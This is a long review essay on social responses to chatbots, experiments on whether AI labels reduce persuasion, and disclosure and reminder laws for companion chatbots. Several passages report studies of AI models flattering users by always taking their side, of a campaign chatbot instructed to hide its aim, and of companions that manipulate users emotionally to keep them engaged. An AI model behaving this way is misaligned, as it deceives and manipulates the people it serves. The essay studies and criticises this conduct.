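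People also seem to judge a robot's words by a different standard than a person's, so the same remark may seem warm from a robot but rather cold from a person. Gambino and colleagues mention an experiment by Edwards and colleagues in which a robot and a human followed the same script. In their written comments, participants described feeling connected to the robot but found the human impersonal.

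Gambino and colleagues suggest that the habits people learn with machines might eventually spread to how they treat each other. Tey and colleagues found some support for this. After the conversation, people who had worked with the supposed AI judged an unrelated person's work more harshly, by 0.24 standard deviations. Gu and colleagues call this "norm leakage". The harsher judgments may also reflect a passing mood, since the same people had shown less positive emotion during the task.

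The theory's proponents have not yet said what the scripts contain. They cite two studies as signs that people adapt to machines. In one, children responded less socially to robots over time, and in the other, adults came over two months to trust a smartphone assistant and see it as a partner. Without an independent description of the scripts, almost any change would count as support for the theory. The differences between labels do not prove that a script exists either, because people could deliberately adjust their manner after deciding that courtesy is wasted on a program.

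### Knowing pretence

People may also treat machines socially because they are playing along. Herbert Clark and Kerstin Fischer argued in 2023 that people see a social robot as a depiction of a social agent, much as they see a puppet. A child at a puppet show can warn the puppet about the crocodile while knowing that both are made of cloth. Similarly, someone who greets a robot receptionist is talking to the character the machine depicts, and can shift attention to the machine itself at any moment, for example to look for its power switch.

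If people are joining in a pretence, they can know better and still respond socially without any mistaken belief or lapse of attention. This also explains why some people refuse to join in, just as some adults feel silly talking to a puppet. Slater's participants behaved as if they had accepted the premise of the scene. The experimenters told them that discomfort might motivate the virtual woman to remember words better, which makes no sense for a computer program, and none of them questioned it.

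Participants' distress is compatible with the theory that they are pretending, since people also cry over fictional characters. Their own accounts are harder to reconcile with it. People who are pretending normally know it and would say so if asked, but the Stanford students denied having been polite to the computer at all.

Bertram Malle and Xuan Zhao replied that Clark and Fischer's theory mixes two claims: that robots are only depictions of agents, and that people think of them that way. The claim about what people think needs its own evidence, and it may be true of only some users.

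Pretence also poorly describes much of what people do with language models. A chatbot gives real advice, whereas an actor playing a doctor can only pretend to give a diagnosis. Cheng and colleagues' participants discussed real conflicts with a model, and their willingness to apologise to a real person rose or fell as a result. They did not need to pretend to take the model's opinion seriously. The theory seems more convincing for companion apps, where users choose a character and name it.

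### Demand, habit and chance

These social responses may not need a special explanation. Paul Dourish, reviewing Reeves and Nass's book, pointed out that the participants were in a laboratory and knew they were helping with science. People in that position tend to cooperate and look for the sensible thing to do. If an experimenter announces that a student and a computer are a team, or that a computer would like some feedback, the student may go along out of courtesy to the experimenter. Psychologists call such pressures demand characteristics.

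Habit explains other cases, such as a routine "please" to a chatbot. This explanation is close to mindlessness but more modest, since people can use polite phrases out of habit without feeling anything towards the machine. Chance can explain some of the remaining cases, probably including much of the original politeness effect.

This sceptical view is right about much of the early evidence, but it cannot explain everything. People cannot easily raise their heart rate to please an experimenter, so the view does not readily explain heart-rate responses. Lazebnik and colleagues' experiment, which found that a human face prolongs politeness to a chatbot, was large enough to avoid the usual worries about small samples. And if participants were only doing what the researchers seemed to want, so many experiments would be unlikely to contradict the researchers' predictions, as Johnson and Gardner's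 did when experienced students turned against a computer on their own team.

### What each explanation predicts

The explanations make different predictions about how people's social responses should change when researchers vary four things. Some of the predictions in the table are inferences, because the people who proposed the theories did not always spell them out.

| Explanation | Told "AI" instead of "human" | Repeated reminders | Busy with another task | More experience with machines |
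|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mindlessness | Little change, unless being social is costly | Weaker while people attend to the reminder | Stronger | Stronger, as use becomes routine |
| Mindful anthropomorphism | Much weaker | Weaker, if they correct the belief | Little change | Weaker, as people learn how machines work |
| Threshold model | Deliberate responses weaker, automatic ones similar | Same as for the label | Automatic responses unchanged | No clear prediction |
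| Scripts for machines | Different in manner | Little further change | The difference in manner remains | Less like responses to people |
| Knowing pretence | Still social, but less in earnest | Little change, unless they spoil the fun | Weaker, if pretending takes attention | No clear prediction |
| Demand, habit and chance | Depends on what seems expected | Weaker, if they signal what is expected | Habits remain | No clear prediction |

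Mindless anthropomorphism has no row because its predictions are the same as those of mindlessness.

Researchers have tested the effect of the label far more than anything else in the table. The label clearly weakens some responses and has little or no detectable effect on others. This rules out the simplest version of mindlessness, in which the label never matters, and the idea that social responses depend entirely on believing that the partner is human. The threshold model and scripts for machines are both consistent with these mixed results, but neither predicted which responses the label would affect.

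Giving people a second task should be the best way to separate mindlessness from pretence, because mindlessness predicts that distracted people will respond more socially, while pretence predicts the opposite. The evidence is thin, though. In Lee's flattery experiments, a second task removed players' suspicion of the computer, as mindlessness predicts, but her results for more and less rational thinkers did not fit that theory.

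The evidence on experience is mixed. In Johnson and colleagues' study, flattery worked better on experienced computer users, which supports the mindlessness explanation. In the Imperial College experiment, younger people were less likely to make up for the agent's exclusion. If younger people have dealt with such agents more, this seems to fit better with the idea that people use scripts for machines. But age is a rough measure of experience, and no other user characteristic made a difference. The researchers themselves expect familiarity with AI agents to make people treat them more automatically as team members.

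The column on reminders matters most to anyone who hopes to protect people by telling them they are talking to an AI, but it has the least evidence from these experiments. Experimenters typically told participants only once what their partner was. The closest thing to a test comes from some of Slater's participants, who said they could go on giving the shocks only by repeatedly reassuring themselves that nothing was really happening. If their accounts are accurate, each reminder worked but wore off within minutes, and it made them more willing to do what the experimenter wanted.

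## Whether telling people it is AI weakens its influence

If people respond socially to machines because they aren't thinking about what they are talking to, labeling a chatbot as AI should weaken that response, at least while they pay attention to the label. Researchers have mostly tested such labels by measuring persuasion. They ask people for an opinion, present an argument under one label or another, and ask again. This is a sensible way to study manipulation, but it measures social treatment less directly than politeness or guilt does, because people can also change their minds because an argument is good.

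### One message under three labels

*Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 1,601 Americans read a short message about one of four policies, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. GPT-4o wrote every message, and the researchers corrected its factual errors. They told some participants that the author was "an expert AI model trained in U.S. policy" and others that it was a human policy expert. A third group read the message with no named author. Everyone rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100 before and after reading.

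The messages moved people's views by 9.74 points on average, and the labels did not significantly change that shift. It was 1.04 points smaller with the AI label than with the human one, with a 95 per cent interval from 2.89 points smaller to 0.80 larger. It was 0.11 points larger with the AI label than with no label. The labels also did not significantly change how accurate people thought the message was or whether they would share it.

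Disbelief does not explain this result, since 92 per cent of the people who saw a label believed it. When the researchers excluded the others, the gap between the AI and human labels grew to 1.82 points, just short of statistical significance. The experiment therefore does not rule out that the AI label modestly weakened the message. At the edge of the main confidence interval, the label would have reduced the message's average effect by about 30 per cent. Older participants responded less to the AI label than to the human one, by 3.13 points, but age was one of five characteristics the researchers examined.

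A law would require labels on AI messages and leave human ones unmarked, so the comparison with no label is more relevant to policy. The largest loss within the interval for that comparison is 1.73 points. But 31 per cent of the people who saw no label already thought that AI had written the message, so a label would have given them no new information.

The label "expert AI" may also have hidden a penalty, because distrust of AI and respect for expertise could cancel out. A plain "AI-generated" label might have reduced persuasion. Gallegos and colleagues chose the wording because developers describe their models in similar terms, and they acknowledge that they cannot separate the two effects. The type of message also made a null result more likely. Gallegos and colleagues had asked for arguments based on evidence and expert endorsement, on policies that few people had firm views about. A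 moving personal story would probably lose more persuasive power from an AI label, since readers would know that nobody had lived through it.

### Where labels do make a difference

Unlike survey participants, who are paid to read to the end, customers who get a sales call can lose interest at once. Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019), in *Machines vs. Humans*, studied more than 6,200 customers who received calls from human workers or from a voice bot with a highly structured script. The calls offered loan renewals, according to *Selling in the Wild* (2026). When the bot did not disclose that it was a bot, it sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When it disclosed this before the conversation, purchases fell by more than 79.7 per cent.

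Customers who knew they were talking to a bot were curt with it and thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic. Their calls were also much shorter, so disclosure may have affected the result partly because they heard less of the offer, although hang-ups alone did not explain it. The negative effect was smaller when the bot's identity was disclosed later in the call or when the customer had experience with AI.

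This result is now mainly of historical interest, because in 2019 people had good reason to expect a phone bot to be useless as soon as they left its script. *Selling in the Wild* describes a more recent field experiment in which a generative AI chatbot raised a retail platform's sales by 16.3 per cent. But that experiment compared the chatbot with no service at all, so it does not show how labelling the chatbot as AI would affect sales today. The older experiment still exposes a gap in the laboratory studies, which rarely let people refuse to listen.

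Labels also reduce influence when they cast doubt on the evidence itself. *Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments in which 7,579 Americans saw social media posts with misleading AI-generated images. In the first, a label saying that AI had generated the image lowered belief in the post's claim by 0.14 standard deviations, and a label saying that the media had been manipulated lowered it by 0.27. In the second, a label that mentioned AI and also warned that the image could mislead people lowered belief by 0.34. Labels that mentioned only AI had little effect on whether people said they would share or like the post.

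A photograph is evidence that an event took place, so someone who learns that AI made the picture loses that reason to believe the event happened. Learning that AI wrote an argument for paying student athletes doesn't change how good the argument is. A careful reader should therefore respond more to a label on an image than to one on an argument, which is consistent with the difference between the results of these experiments and those of Gallegos and colleagues.

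In *Visible sources and invisible risks*, Lin and Zhang (2026) had 433 people in China rate the credibility of eight posts about food and health, four true and four false. GPT-4 wrote all eight in the style of Weibo, a Chinese social media platform. Some carried a red warning that the content "was detected as being generated by AI". The warning lowered the credibility of true posts by about 0.2 points on a five-point scale but raised the credibility of false posts, by about 0.7 points according to the published coefficients.

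Lin and Zhang suggest that people see machines as objective, which makes false claims that sound factual more believable, but also as cold and lacking human expertise, which makes true explanations less believable. But the readers did not know which posts were true, so the label must have acted on some other difference between them. That difference may have been how believable the posts were to begin with. In a pretest, the researchers had selected true posts that scored above 3.5 and false ones that scored between 1.5 and 2.5. If the label simply made people less sure of their own judgement, it would have moved the ratings of both kinds of post towards the middle of the scale. This would still be a bad result for a warning label, but it would not mean that people trust AI more when it is wrong. The study used only eight posts, all on food and health, so the finding needs repeating before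 anyone designs a label around it.

Most other studies find that disclosure lowers people's opinion of the content or its source. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025) found that AI labels made content seem less accurate but had limited other effects. *LLM or Human?* (2026) reviews thirteen experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which people had less trust in individuals and organisations that disclosed using AI. Such ratings are a poor guide to influence, since a reader can think less of an author and still be convinced.

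### Conversations with a supposed person

Labeling a machine as AI might matter more in a conversation than in a single message, because a conversation gives the machine more chances to behave socially. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) asked 955 people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed or another belief of theirs that experts reject. GPT-4o then used facts to try to talk them out of it over two rounds of chat. The researchers told some people they were chatting with an AI and others that they were chatting with an "expert".

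Confidence in conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points out of 100, and confidence in the other beliefs fell by about 5. The label made no significant difference. But the researchers never explicitly said that the expert was human. Afterwards, 45 per cent of the expert group described their partner in a way that showed they thought it was a person, 21 per cent suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell. Excluding those who suspected an AI did not change the result.

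*Artificial Influence?* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) helps separate the effect of seeming human from the effect of seeming expert. The researchers recruited 1,690 Americans who held at least one false or unsupported belief. Most had a conversation with ChatGPT, but were told that their partner was ChatGPT, an expert on the topic, or another survey respondent who disagreed with them. Participants became less certain of their belief under all three descriptions. The supposed expert reduced certainty more than the supposed respondent did, but the partner described as ChatGPT did not. Being described as an expert therefore seems to have made the partner more persuasive, while being described as human gave it no clear advantage. This strengthens the suspicion that the word "expert" in Gallegos and colleagues' AI label partly explains their results.

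A newer experiment found that the AI label clearly weakened persuasion. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, recruited people in the United States and Britain with negative attitudes to the COVID-19 vaccine. Over three rounds, participants debated Claude Sonnet 4, a language model from Anthropic, about a conspiracy theory they believed. Some knew it was an AI, while others thought it was a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker. Confidence in the theory fell by about 7 points under the AI label and 13 under the human labels, a difference of 0.30 standard deviations.

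Ballot and colleagues had predicted the opposite, because they expected people to feel less threatened when a machine corrected them. Instead, participants felt more threatened by the supposed AI and thought it less neutral. The researchers suggest that people care more about the source when the subject is their own health, and that public opinion of AI may have worsened since Boissin and colleagues collected their data.

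Some of the difference may come from the researchers' decision to exclude 87 people who doubted that their supposedly human partner was human. Judging by the reported sample sizes, about 182 people remained in that group, so roughly a third were excluded. Suspicious people may also be harder to persuade, and the AI group still included them. Including the 87 would have reduced the gap from 6 points to about 4 if they had changed their minds only as much as the AI group did, and to less than 2 if they had not changed their minds at all. The excluded people were similar to the others in age, education and initial belief, but none of these measures how suspicious someone is.

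These experiments compare people who believe their partner is human with people who know it is an AI. They therefore measure how much influence a chatbot could gain by posing as a person, but not how a label changes its influence when nobody has lied about what it is.

### When everyone already knows

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) tested the effect of labelling a chatbot as AI in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*. In July 2026, 1,500 adults in the United Kingdom each had a short conversation with a chatbot that argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign. One group saw no label, while another saw a prominent "AI-generated" label before the chat and a banner throughout it. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 without the label and by 13.1 points with it.

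This is stronger evidence than a lack of statistical significance, because the researchers had decided in advance to treat differences smaller than 3.7 points as practically equivalent to none, and the results ruled out anything larger. The label stayed on the screen, but it also had practically no effect on how warmly people felt towards the chatbot. Warmth is closer to a social response than agreement with a policy is.

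The label most likely made no meaningful difference because people already knew they were talking to an AI. In every group, 98 to 99 per cent said afterwards that they had talked to an AI chatbot, and 29.5 per cent of the unlabelled group wrongly remembered seeing a label. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that 94 per cent of people correctly identified a language model as an AI when it tried to persuade them in live conversations. A label could still remind people of what they already know, but any such reminder evidently had no meaningful effect here.

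A third group in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment saw the same label together with the chatbot's actual instructions, which revealed the position it would argue for, its methods, and its orders to hide its aim. The shift in support fell to 6.3 points, about half of what it had been. People argued back more in their minds, felt 5 points colder towards the chatbot than the group with the plain label, and disapproved more of the campaign. The researchers can't say which part of the disclosure was responsible, and the effect may fade as people get used to such notices. Still, the experiment shows that participants could discount the chatbot's arguments when they had a reason to.

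Other informative warnings have worked. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that a model persuaded people less after they were warned that it was politically biased. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), participants took a lesson in which they played a language model in training. The lesson reduced by 42 per cent the odds that an AI would later persuade them. If an AI persuaded half of an untrained group, it would persuade about 37 per cent of a trained one. The reduction was only just statistically significant.

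But a warning about flattery had much less effect. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a conflict from their own lives with a model that always took their side. A banner that read "This chatbot is AI, not human" had no detectable effect on anything they measured. Two stronger banners warned that the chatbot might agree with users even when they were wrong, and one added that this could harm their relationships and well-being. Both reduced trust in the chatbot, but neither significantly changed how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends.

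The article's title is stronger than its results justify. The researchers had planned to conclude that a warning did not meaningfully reduce the chatbot's influence only if they could rule out a reduction of 0.15 standard deviations. For how strongly people felt they were in the right, the intervals for the two stronger warnings include reductions of up to 0.19 and 0.20, so by that rule the question is still open. Still, the warnings probably did not remove most of the influence. In the live chats of Cheng and colleagues, the gap between a sycophantic and a critical model was about 0.6 standard deviations, calculated from the published margin of error, so a reduction of 0.20 would remove only about a third of it.

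Separating the effect of flattery from that of trusted advice would require a test in which people know that the praise carries no information. Ibrahim and colleagues came close to running this test, but they warned people only that the chatbot "may" agree with them when they are wrong, so people could still think they were right this time. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's disclosure was much more definite because it quoted the instructions for the conversation people were about to have. People may also be less eager to find fault with a chatbot that defends them than with one that is trying to change their minds. Ibrahim and colleagues' warnings did not reduce the feeling of being understood and cared for, which would fit an emotional response that persists even when people doubt the adviser.

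### Good arguments work whoever makes them

Telling people that they are dealing with an AI may fail to weaken its influence because they treat the machine as a person without thinking. As with sycophantic advice, a label will also make no difference if people are judging the argument, so its failure doesn't show which is happening.

The fuller disclosure weakened the chatbot's influence, which suggests that people's responses are not completely automatic, though they could still be reading carefully. A reader who knows that a campaign told the chatbot to present its case and hide its aim has reason to suspect that it is leaving out facts on the other side, but a reader who knows only that it is an AI does not.

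In the wider literature on persuasion, people also respond to machines and humans about equally. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* describes a meta-analysis by Huang and Wang of 121 experiments with 53,977 people. AI and human communicators changed attitudes and behaviour about equally, but AI had less effect on people's stated intentions. We would expect this if content mattered most, but again it doesn't rule out an equally strong social response to both.

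A better test is to add social behaviour and see whether persuasion increases. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 argue with Americans about immigration in one experiment and about teachers' political views in another. Some people read a single generic message, while others had a six-turn conversation. All the approaches moved attitudes by roughly 2.5 to 4 points, and conversation had no clear advantage, even though the experiments could have detected a difference of 2 points. If people were yielding to a social partner, a conversation should have moved them more than a single message. The result therefore fits persuasion by content better, although the conversations and messages also differed in other ways that could have offset a social effect.

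The content of a bad argument can persuade people even if they don't treat its author as a social partner. In *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (2025), a misleading article influenced people's reasoning whether they thought a human or an AI had written it. Lowering their general trust in AI did not remove this influence.

*Label Over Logic?* (2026) reports that people judged identical arguments differently depending on whether they were labelled as written by a human, an AI or both. This can be reasonable, because most arguments rest on facts that readers cannot check, so they have to decide how far to trust the source. Even when an AI label makes an argument less persuasive, then, this does not prove that people are responding socially. The customers in Luo and colleagues' study may have refused to buy because they felt no obligation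 to a machine, or because they doubted that it understood loans.

### Varying the label and the manner together

Separating these explanations requires an experiment that varies both the label and the partner's manner, as Shechtman and Horowitz's did. Under each label, the partner would make the same points in either a warm, personal manner or a plain one. Researchers should also vary the strength of the arguments, to check that people are paying attention to them. The table shows what each explanation predicts for persuasion.

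| Explanation | Warm manner, "human" label | Warm manner, "AI" label | Stronger arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| People judge the content | No gain | No gain | Large gain under both labels |
| A social response that knowledge does not weaken | Gain | Equal gain | No clear prediction |
| A social response that depends on believing the partner is human | Gain | Smaller gain or none | No clear prediction |

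The second row is the strong form of the claim that people treat computers as social actors.

Boissin and colleagues used most of this design. They varied the label and also instructed GPT-4o to write either in a neutral style or like a person in conversation. Neither the label nor the style significantly affected how much people's beliefs changed, and the effect of one did not depend on the other. This matches the first row, though the experiment did not vary the strength of the arguments.

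The article also reports a Bayes factor, which measures how much better one model predicts the data than another. It favoured a model without label or style by more than 500,000 to one over a model with six extra terms, for the label, the style and all their combinations with each other and with the type of belief. Spread evenly over the six terms, that is about nine to one against each, which is good evidence against an effect but much weaker than the overall figure suggests. The uncertainty about whether the "expert" was human also makes the test of the label less sharp than intended.

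The label may still have changed how people behaved. Those told that their partner was an AI used a slightly narrower vocabulary than those told it was an expert. The researchers checked many features of the language, so this could be chance, but other studies have also found that people write differently to machines. If the difference is real, people wrote differently to an AI even though the facts changed their minds just as much.

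Cheng and colleagues varied the style of sycophantic advice in one experiment and its label in another, so they could not test whether warmth matters more when people think the adviser is human. *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026) varied both who wrote a reply and who the label said wrote it. The true author had a large effect on the reply's rated quality and the label had a small one, with no significant interaction. But human and AI authors differ in much more than their social manner, so this result does not isolate the effect of warmth.

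Even a perfect version of this experiment would show little about social responses if it measured only belief in a factual claim, because social behaviour may add little to the effect of the facts. It would be better to measure compliance with a request that no argument supports. The partner could give some participants generous help with a task and others hardly any, then ask them all to spend ten minutes on a dull job without giving a reason. Those who received generous help would have a favour to return. If generous help increased compliance as much under the AI label as under the human one, the content of an argument could not explain the increase, and knowing that the partner was a machine would have made no difference to it.

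## Laws that require chatbots to say they are not human

By December 2026, laws in the European Union, California and New York required some chatbots to disclose that they are machines. These notices can correct people who mistake a chatbot for a person. Lawmakers also hope the notices will weaken a chatbot's influence on people who already know it is a machine. The evidence for the first effect is much stronger. People who think their partner is human often cooperate with it more, feel closer to it or buy more from it than people who know it is a machine, so correcting the belief should change what they do. But researchers who put a banner on a chatbot that people already recognised as AI detected no change in its influence.

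### Europe's notice and its exception for the obvious

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design chatbots and other interactive AI systems so that people learn they are dealing with AI by the time the interaction begins. Article 50 began to apply on 2 August 2026, according to Morgan Lewis' *EU AI Act's Transparency Rules* (2026). An amendment to the Act, the Digital Omnibus, had come into force six days earlier and postponed several other duties. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, explains that the only Article 50 duty delayed was the marking of AI-generated content by systems already on the market, so the disclosure rule for chatbots still took effect in August.

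A company does not have to give the notice if it would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person that they are dealing with AI. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) interpret this exception narrowly. It covers a coding assistant that only professional developers can use or a character in a single-player video game, but not a chatbot open to the general public, because children and other vulnerable people may use it.

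A popular chatbot must therefore tell users that it is an AI even though nearly all of them recognise it as one, as they did in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment. The Commission's reason is that people can know chatbots exist and still fail to recognise one. This is convincing for phone calls, social media accounts and emails from AI agents, where nobody has chosen to talk to a machine. It is less convincing for an app that people open to talk to an AI, though an unnecessary notice at the start is only a minor inconvenience.

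The guidelines also say that a line in the terms and conditions is not enough, and neither is calling the program an "assistant". A system must disclose what it is whenever someone asks or seems confused. This may be the most useful requirement for correcting false beliefs, because it informs people when they need the information and doesn't bother anyone else.

The guidelines do not bind the courts. The European Commission approved a draft in July. Its *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) explained that the guidelines would apply only after formal adoption, once all the translations were ready. By 5 November, the page for the Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) described them as adopted and offered translations.

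According to the guidelines, the notice should help people make informed decisions, avoid relying too much on AI and adjust how far they trust it. Knowing that a chatbot is a machine achieves only some of these aims. People can rely too much on a satnav without mistaking it for a person, and they would need to know how often a system is wrong to adjust their trust sensibly.

The Commission thinks one prominent notice is probably enough for most chatbots. It expects periodic reminders to be necessary in riskier cases, including AI companions, to which users may become emotionally attached. This assumes that people can know a chatbot is a machine without keeping it in mind, and that reminding them will protect them. The Commission's guidelines also warn of "banner blindness", in which people stop noticing a message they see too often. The guidelines recommend fitting notices to the context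 but set no interval for the reminders.

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies if the technique appreciably impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is likely to cause significant harm. What the person believes about the machine does not matter, so a companion that openly calls itself an AI can still break the law. The Commission's guidelines confirm that complying with Article 50 does not make a system lawful. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the 2026 amendment, the amendment rolled back nothing already in force, so it did not weaken the ban.

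The ban on manipulative techniques could help people who already know that a chatbot is a machine, but it is hard to apply. A regulator would have to show that the technique changed a decision and that significant harm was at least likely. Spending an extra hour online because a companion chatbot sounded hurt would be unlikely to meet that standard on its own. It is also unclear whether flattery that a company never intended counts as purposefully manipulative.

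### Two Californian laws and one from New York

California's first bot law, in force since July 2019, forbids using a bot online to mislead someone about the bot's artificial identity in order to sell something or influence a vote by deception. An operator who clearly discloses the bot is not liable under this law. The law thus treats mistaken identity as the source of the harm and does not restrict bots that sell to people openly.

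The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), which regulates companion chatbots, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to LexBlog. It covers programs that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations, but not bots used only for customer service. The operator must notify users that the chatbot is not human if a reasonable person would otherwise think it was. An adult who downloads an app advertised as an AI friend may therefore never receive this notice.

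The rules are stricter when the operator knows that a user is a minor. The operator must tell the user that they are talking to AI and, in continuing conversations, remind them at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. Anyone harmed by a violation can sue for damages of at least $1,000.

An earlier version of the bill went much further. It aimed to address "the emotional manipulation risks posed by companion chatbots", according to an analysis of the July 2025 text, the California Legislature's *SB 243* (2025). According to another analysis, the California State Assembly's *SB 243*, operators would have had to take reasonable steps to stop companions from encouraging people to use them more or giving rewards at unpredictable intervals, as slot machines do to keep people playing. Every user, adult or child, would have seen a notice at the start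 and every three hours.

The final law leaves out the limits on how companion chatbots keep people engaged and the reminders for adults. It does require operators to have a protocol for responding to suicidal thoughts, which protects users whatever they believe about the chatbot. Otherwise, it mainly protects adults from mistaking the chatbot for a human, which users of companion apps rarely do.

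New York's law, in force since 5 November 2025, covers all users of AI companions. The New York State Senate's *Section 1702. Notifications* (2025) requires a notice at the beginning of an interaction, though not more than once a day, and at least every three hours if the interaction continues. The notice must state that the user is not communicating with a human. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day, according to Carpenter Wellington's *New State AI Companion Chatbot Laws Impose Safety Standards*.

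Because New York's law makes no exception for users who already know the chatbot is not human, it evidently has a purpose beyond correcting mistakes. The governor's announcement, reproduced in Flack Broadcasting's *Governor Hochul Announces Safeguards for AI Companions Operating in New York State*, lists the notices under "Interrupt extended use". An interruption could help people even if they learn nothing new from it, since it gives them a moment to decide whether to continue. A message saying "take a break" would serve that purpose more directly, but New York does not require one.

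Much of people's time with companions may also come in sessions too short to trigger the three-hour reminder. In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*, Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026) had 22 adults chat for a month with Day, a companion built on a language model. They talked for about 75 hours over 192 sessions, an average of 23 minutes per session. Heavy users of commercial apps may talk for much longer at a time. But neither American law specifies whether a pause restarts the three-hour count. If it does, someone who returns to a companion twenty times a day could see only New York's daily notice.

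China's internet regulator published a draft of its rules on human-like AI services for comment in December 2025. The draft required providers to state clearly that the user was interacting with AI, and to show pop-up reminders at first use, at each new login and when they detected signs of dependence. Providers also had to suggest a break after two hours of continuous use. The draft prohibited emotional manipulation, designs intended to replace social contact or create dependence, and companions that obstruct users who want to leave. Reminders triggered by signs of dependence would reach the people who most concern lawmakers, but providers would have to monitor users' emotional states to find them.

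The table compares the notices these rules require and what each can do.

| Rule | Who must receive a notice | When | What the notice can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Anyone dealing directly with AI, unless it is obvious | By the first interaction, with reminders probably needed for companions | Correct a false belief, while reminders try to keep knowledge in mind |
| California's 2019 bot law | People whom a bot would otherwise deceive about a sale or a vote | Not specified | Correct a false belief |
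| California's SB 243, adults | Users who would otherwise take a companion for a human | Not specified | Correct a false belief |
| California's SB 243, known minors | All of them | Once, then at least every three hours of continuing use | Correct a false belief, keep knowledge in mind and prompt a break |
| New York's companion law | All users | At the start, at most daily, then at least every three hours of continuing use | Correct a false belief, keep knowledge in mind and interrupt use |
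| China's draft of December 2025 | All users | First use, each login and signs of dependence, with a break notice after two hours | Correct a false belief, keep knowledge in mind and prompt a break |

### Whether reminders could do harm

In February 2026, Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argued in an opinion article in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* that periodic reminders that a chatbot is not human may be useless, or even harmful, to the people they are supposed to protect. The University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarises their reasoning. They first observe that people in relationships with chatbots become attached even though they know what their companions are. Studies of Replika users, including one by the two researchers, support this observation well.

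Reminding people that a companion chatbot is a machine could strengthen their attachment to it. People confide in chatbots partly because they expect a machine not to judge them or gossip. A reminder might therefore encourage them to reveal more, and confiding tends to make people feel closer.

This argument is hard to reconcile with the previous one. If a reminder cannot weaken attachment because users already know they are talking to a machine, it should not make them feel safer about confiding either. Both claims could be true if the reminder makes users think of the machine's discretion without changing how close they feel to it, but it might equally make them think that the machine may not care. On average, people also seem to disclose about as much to artificial partners as to human ones, although the studies that Zhou and colleagues pooled were not about companions.

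The third concern is that reminders could distress users. Some users feel supported by a companion chatbot but sad that it is not human, which researchers have called a "bittersweet paradox". Reminding an isolated person that her only confidant is a program could make her feel lonelier. At worst, the two researchers fear, a vulnerable user might want to leave this reality to join the chatbot. They point to such a wish in the final message of a young person who died by suicide.

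One message does not show that reminders increase this risk, or that a reminder played any part in the death. Laestadius gives somewhat closer evidence in an interview for *Should chatbots remind you that they're not real?* (Kokal, 2026). Some users in the Replika study described feeling suicidal after their companion behaved in ways that broke the illusion. But those companions had become erratic, which is a bigger shock than a line of text from the app. The comparison is more worrying if the companion has to deliver the reminder itself during a conversation about something painful. A notice at the edge of the screen would leave the character intact, but it would be easier to ignore.

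Neither researcher opposes honesty about what a chatbot is. Laestadius told Kokal that a chatbot should never lie about what it is and that companies should not be allowed to market one ambiguously. Both also accept that reminders may be useful in some contexts, and want studies of when to send them.

### The case for reminders and the missing trials

Kokal mentions that an expert panel of the American Psychological Association has encouraged developers to build in such notifications. There are reasonable arguments for them even though most users know they are talking to a machine. Some of Slater's participants described reassuring themselves, which suggests that thinking about a fact people already know can change how they feel, at least for a few minutes.

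People who know that a chatbot isn't human can still make other mistakes about it. Laestadius observes that they can still feel it is "a bit sentient". *Chatbots Are Not People* (Claypool 2023), from the American consumer group Public Citizen, warned that even clearly labelled systems can lead users to believe there is a sentient mind behind the words. Yun and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which one in five American adults believed that some AI systems were already sentient.

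"You are not talking to a human" does not contradict that belief. A separate bill in the New York State Senate would have required companions to say something that does contradict it, that they were "unable to feel human emotion". Higley (2026), in *Ask the expert*, an interview with Campos-Castillo, attributes this wording to the law now in force, but the enacted section does not contain it. The bill's wording would be a stronger message, so it might also cause more distress. Requiring it would also put the state's authority behind one answer to a question that philosophers still dispute.

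Reminders might matter more for children, who may be less sure what a chatbot is, and for adults whose beliefs change over months of conversation. These are plausible reasons to test reminders, but Campos-Castillo told Higley that there was no clear evidence that reminders prevent attachment. The evidence of harm that she and Laestadius give in these interviews and in the university's summary is also indirect.

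The experiments closest to testing these laws, by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr and by Ibrahim and colleagues, found no detectable effect of a plain AI banner. But both measured the results of a single conversation, and most participants had no existing relationship with the chatbot. The results are therefore evidence against large immediate benefits for ordinary users, but they provide little evidence about isolated users who see a reminder every day.

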